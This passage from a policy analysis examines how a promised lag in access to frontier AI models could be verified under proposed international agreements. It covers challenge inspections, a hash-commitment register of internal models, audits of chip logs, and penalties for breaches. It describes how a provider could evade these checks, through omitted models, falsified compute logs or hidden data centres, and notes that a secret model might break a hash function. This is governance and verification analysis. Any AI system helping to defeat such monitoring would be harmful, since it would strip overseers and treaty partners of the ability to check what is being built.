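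Belfield would limit inspections, perhaps to checking random chips or racks in the largest data centres for tampering with the remote monitoring. One reason is that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, because they feared losing trade secrets.

The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty but changes who can stop them.

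| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request an inspection | Any member | Any member |
| Condition for going ahead | No three-quarters vote against it | Consensus of the council, at first the United States and China |
| Inspectors | No nationals of either state concerned | People both states approve |
| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
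| Limit | 84 hours per inspection | 20 inspections per country per year |

The consensus rule would make a promised lag unworkable. If the United States were the provider, it could veto every inspection of its own companies.

The draft protects informants much better than the whistleblower laws of California and the EU do. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and obliges member states to offer asylum and safe travel. An informant can report a false declaration to the coalition or to any member state, so an engineer could go straight to the recipient's embassy if the recipient were a member. Scher and colleagues leave out payments to informants, noting that some may see these as paying citizens to act against their own countries.

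### From limiting development to dating a model

Neither proposal aims to give a recipient timely access. Under the MIRI draft, members can access models they did not train only if the owner agrees. Belfield wants the agency to spread the benefits of AI through skills, computing infrastructure and joint projects rather than deadlines. Several things would have to change before inspections like these could show how old a supplied model is.

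The provider would have to declare the models its staff use as well as its training runs. The verifier would learn from advance notice of a run that a model was coming, but not when staff began using it. Notices of large runs would also miss many improvements, because a company can improve a finished model with fairly little further training. Some of OpenAI's main releases in 2025 and 2026 came only four weeks apart, although Belfield assumes that most progress comes in big jumps every one to two years. A list of models would therefore need updating at least monthly.

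Both proposals try to detect forbidden training, but inspectors verifying a lag would also need to know which model the chips are running for the company's staff. Scher and colleagues warn that checking what existing models are doing is much harder than checking whether someone is making a new one. Verifying a lag is easier than checking models' activity in general because inspectors mostly have to identify the model, not judge whether its work is dangerous.

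The recipient would need the right to trigger an inspection without the provider's consent, with a limit to protect the provider from constant requests. Twenty 84-hour inspections a year would put inspectors on site for a total of 70 days. Two a year, plus some random visits, would probably be enough.

The verifier should also share only what the recipient needs to check the lag. The technical body in the MIRI draft passes everything it learns to both the United States and China, so China would receive an American provider's secrets. The provider may accept inspections more readily if the recipient's data centres are also inspected, to check its promise not to train frontier models.

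### A sealed register of internal models

A provider could fix its declarations in advance without revealing them. The register described here is based on a standard cryptographic tool called a commitment and does not come from either proposal.

A commitment relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters called the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and a small change to the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same fingerprint.

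1. At the end of each month, the provider lists every model its staff use for real work, with the date each entered use and its scores on agreed tests.
2. It adds a long random number r and calculates the fingerprint c = H(list, r), where H is the hash function.
3. It sends c to the verifier and the recipient, who record the date.
4. Ninety days later, it gives them the list and r. They repeat the calculation and check that the result is c.

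The random number stops outsiders from guessing. Without it, a rival could calculate the fingerprints of many likely lists until one matched.

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Under this scheme, Anthropic would have lodged a fingerprint of its February list on 28 February and opened the list on 29 May, four days after the recipient's access was due. Opening it would reveal little, because an honest provider would already have supplied something as good as every model on the list. The delay is longest when a model enters use on the first of the month. If staff had started on 1 March, the list would have opened on 29 June, 30 days after the deadline. Weekly lists would cut the longest delay to about a week.

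The register prevents a provider from waiting to see whether anyone asks questions and then rewriting its dates. Suppose, as in the engineer's case, that staff start using a model on 1 July and the provider later declares a start date of 1 November. If the July list includes the model, opening it exposes the lie. If the July list does not include the model, the provider must have decided to cheat by the end of July and submitted further false lists in August, September and October.

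But the fingerprint proves only that the list has not changed. A provider that leaves its best model off every list will pass this check every month, just as Syria passed inspections of the weapons it had declared.

Other people can at least check an opened list against what they know. An engineer who had used the model in July would see that it was missing. Public announcements could also expose an omission. By October 2026, for example, a complete register would have had to include the unreleased model that Anthropic used to find critical software flaws.

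The main drawback for the provider is that an opened list could show how many models it develops and how quickly they improve. The provider could reveal less by listing only models that beat its previous best. It should also leave a sealed copy of each list with the verifier, so that it can't later claim to have lost the random number. If the provider's government forbids it to open a list, the agreement should treat the list as missing and therefore as a breach, as with a missing certificate.

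The choice of hash function needs care, since unreleased models have already found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. A provider whose secret model could break the hash function might be able to replace an old list with a false one that had the same fingerprint. Lodging two fingerprints from unrelated hash functions would make this much harder.

### Looking for a missing model in computing records

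A hidden model needs chips for training and then for use. If the provider logs what each chip does, the entries should account for all the time the chips were available. Every large training run in the log should lead to a model on the list or a documented failure. The provider should also file a fingerprint of the log each month, so that it cannot alter the log before an inspection.

Suppose a provider has 500,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half the rated speed of an H100. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so training a model with 10^26 operations takes

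10^26 / (5 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 million chip-days

The provider's chips supply 45 million chip-days in 90 days, so the run uses about 5% of them. To hide the run, the provider must either leave a 5% gap in the log or fill it with false entries, such as recording the training as work for customers.

The verifier could find false entries by adapting the reruns in the MIRI draft. It would pick entries at random, repeat the recorded work on the recorded model and compare the results. If 5% of the entries are false, the chance that 100 checks include at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%.

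A small team using the finished model might need only 2,000 chips, or 0.4% of the provider's computing, and 100 checks would have a 33% chance of including a false entry. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 750 checks. The verifier would have to run them inside the provider's data centres, because many entries would contain customers' private requests. It would also have to work quickly if the provider keeps the traffic for only 30 days, as Anthropic does with its strongest models.

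Hidden training will also become harder to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If training a model takes 5% of a provider's quarterly computing this year, training an equally capable one would take less than 2% next year with the same stock of chips.

A provider might also use chips that are not in the log. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000, so a site with 2,000 chips might escape notice. Their draft also allows lighter monitoring of sensitive facilities such as military data centres. If the provider is a state, it could run its best model in one of these, and inspectors might not have enough access to detect it.

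### Remedies for a breach discovered late

A register and a right to inspect could shorten a breach. In the July example, the false date would delay access by four months, from 1 October to 1 February. The July list opens at the end of October. If an engineer notices at once that the model is missing, even a challenge inspection that took as long as the chemical weapons treaty allows could confirm the breach by about the end of November. The recipient could then get access two months late instead of four. If nobody notices, the breach could last for years.

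The precedents offer few useful penalties. Members of the chemical weapons treaty took away Syria's voting rights and restored them only in July 2026, under its new government (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). Losing its vote did not make the Assad government correct its declaration. The treaty also lets members refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The penalties in the MIRI draft range from extra monitoring and sanctions to military strikes as a last resort. Strikes would be far out of proportion to a late software delivery, and the council needs consensus even for the milder measures.

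Belfield's remedy of withholding chips might work for a recipient such as the Netherlands or Japan, whose companies make equipment essential to chip production, but most recipients have nothing comparable to withhold.

Extra access is the most natural remedy for a short breach. A provider that was four months late with one model could deliver each of the next two improvements two months early, reducing a three-month lag to one month. But the recipient would again be relying on the provider's dates. Lower prices or more computing time would be safer because the recipient can observe them. Neither would fully compensate a recipient whose companies had lost an important market in the meantime.

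Penalties have to allow for the chance that cheating goes undiscovered. If four extra months of exclusive use are worth $1 billion to the provider, and the chance of discovery is one in four, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Counting each false monthly list as a separate offence would make the penalty grow with the length of the breach. The provider should deposit the money in a third country beforehand, because a powerful state could refuse to pay.

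The most serious remedy is to release the recipient from its promise not to develop frontier AI. This should require a finding by the verifier, so that a recipient cannot invent a grievance as an excuse to start building. It should also apply only to deliberate omissions or repeated delays. A provider that misses a deadline by a week because of a technical fault should not lose the main benefit of the agreement.

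The threat of release is weak if the recipient cannot build a model. To make it credible, the agreement could let the recipient keep a research team and some large data centres, and train models up to a set limit below the frontier. The provider would then have to accept that the recipient could break its own promise more quickly. The recipient would also have to pay for capacity that it hopes never to use, which reduces the savings that made the bargain attractive.
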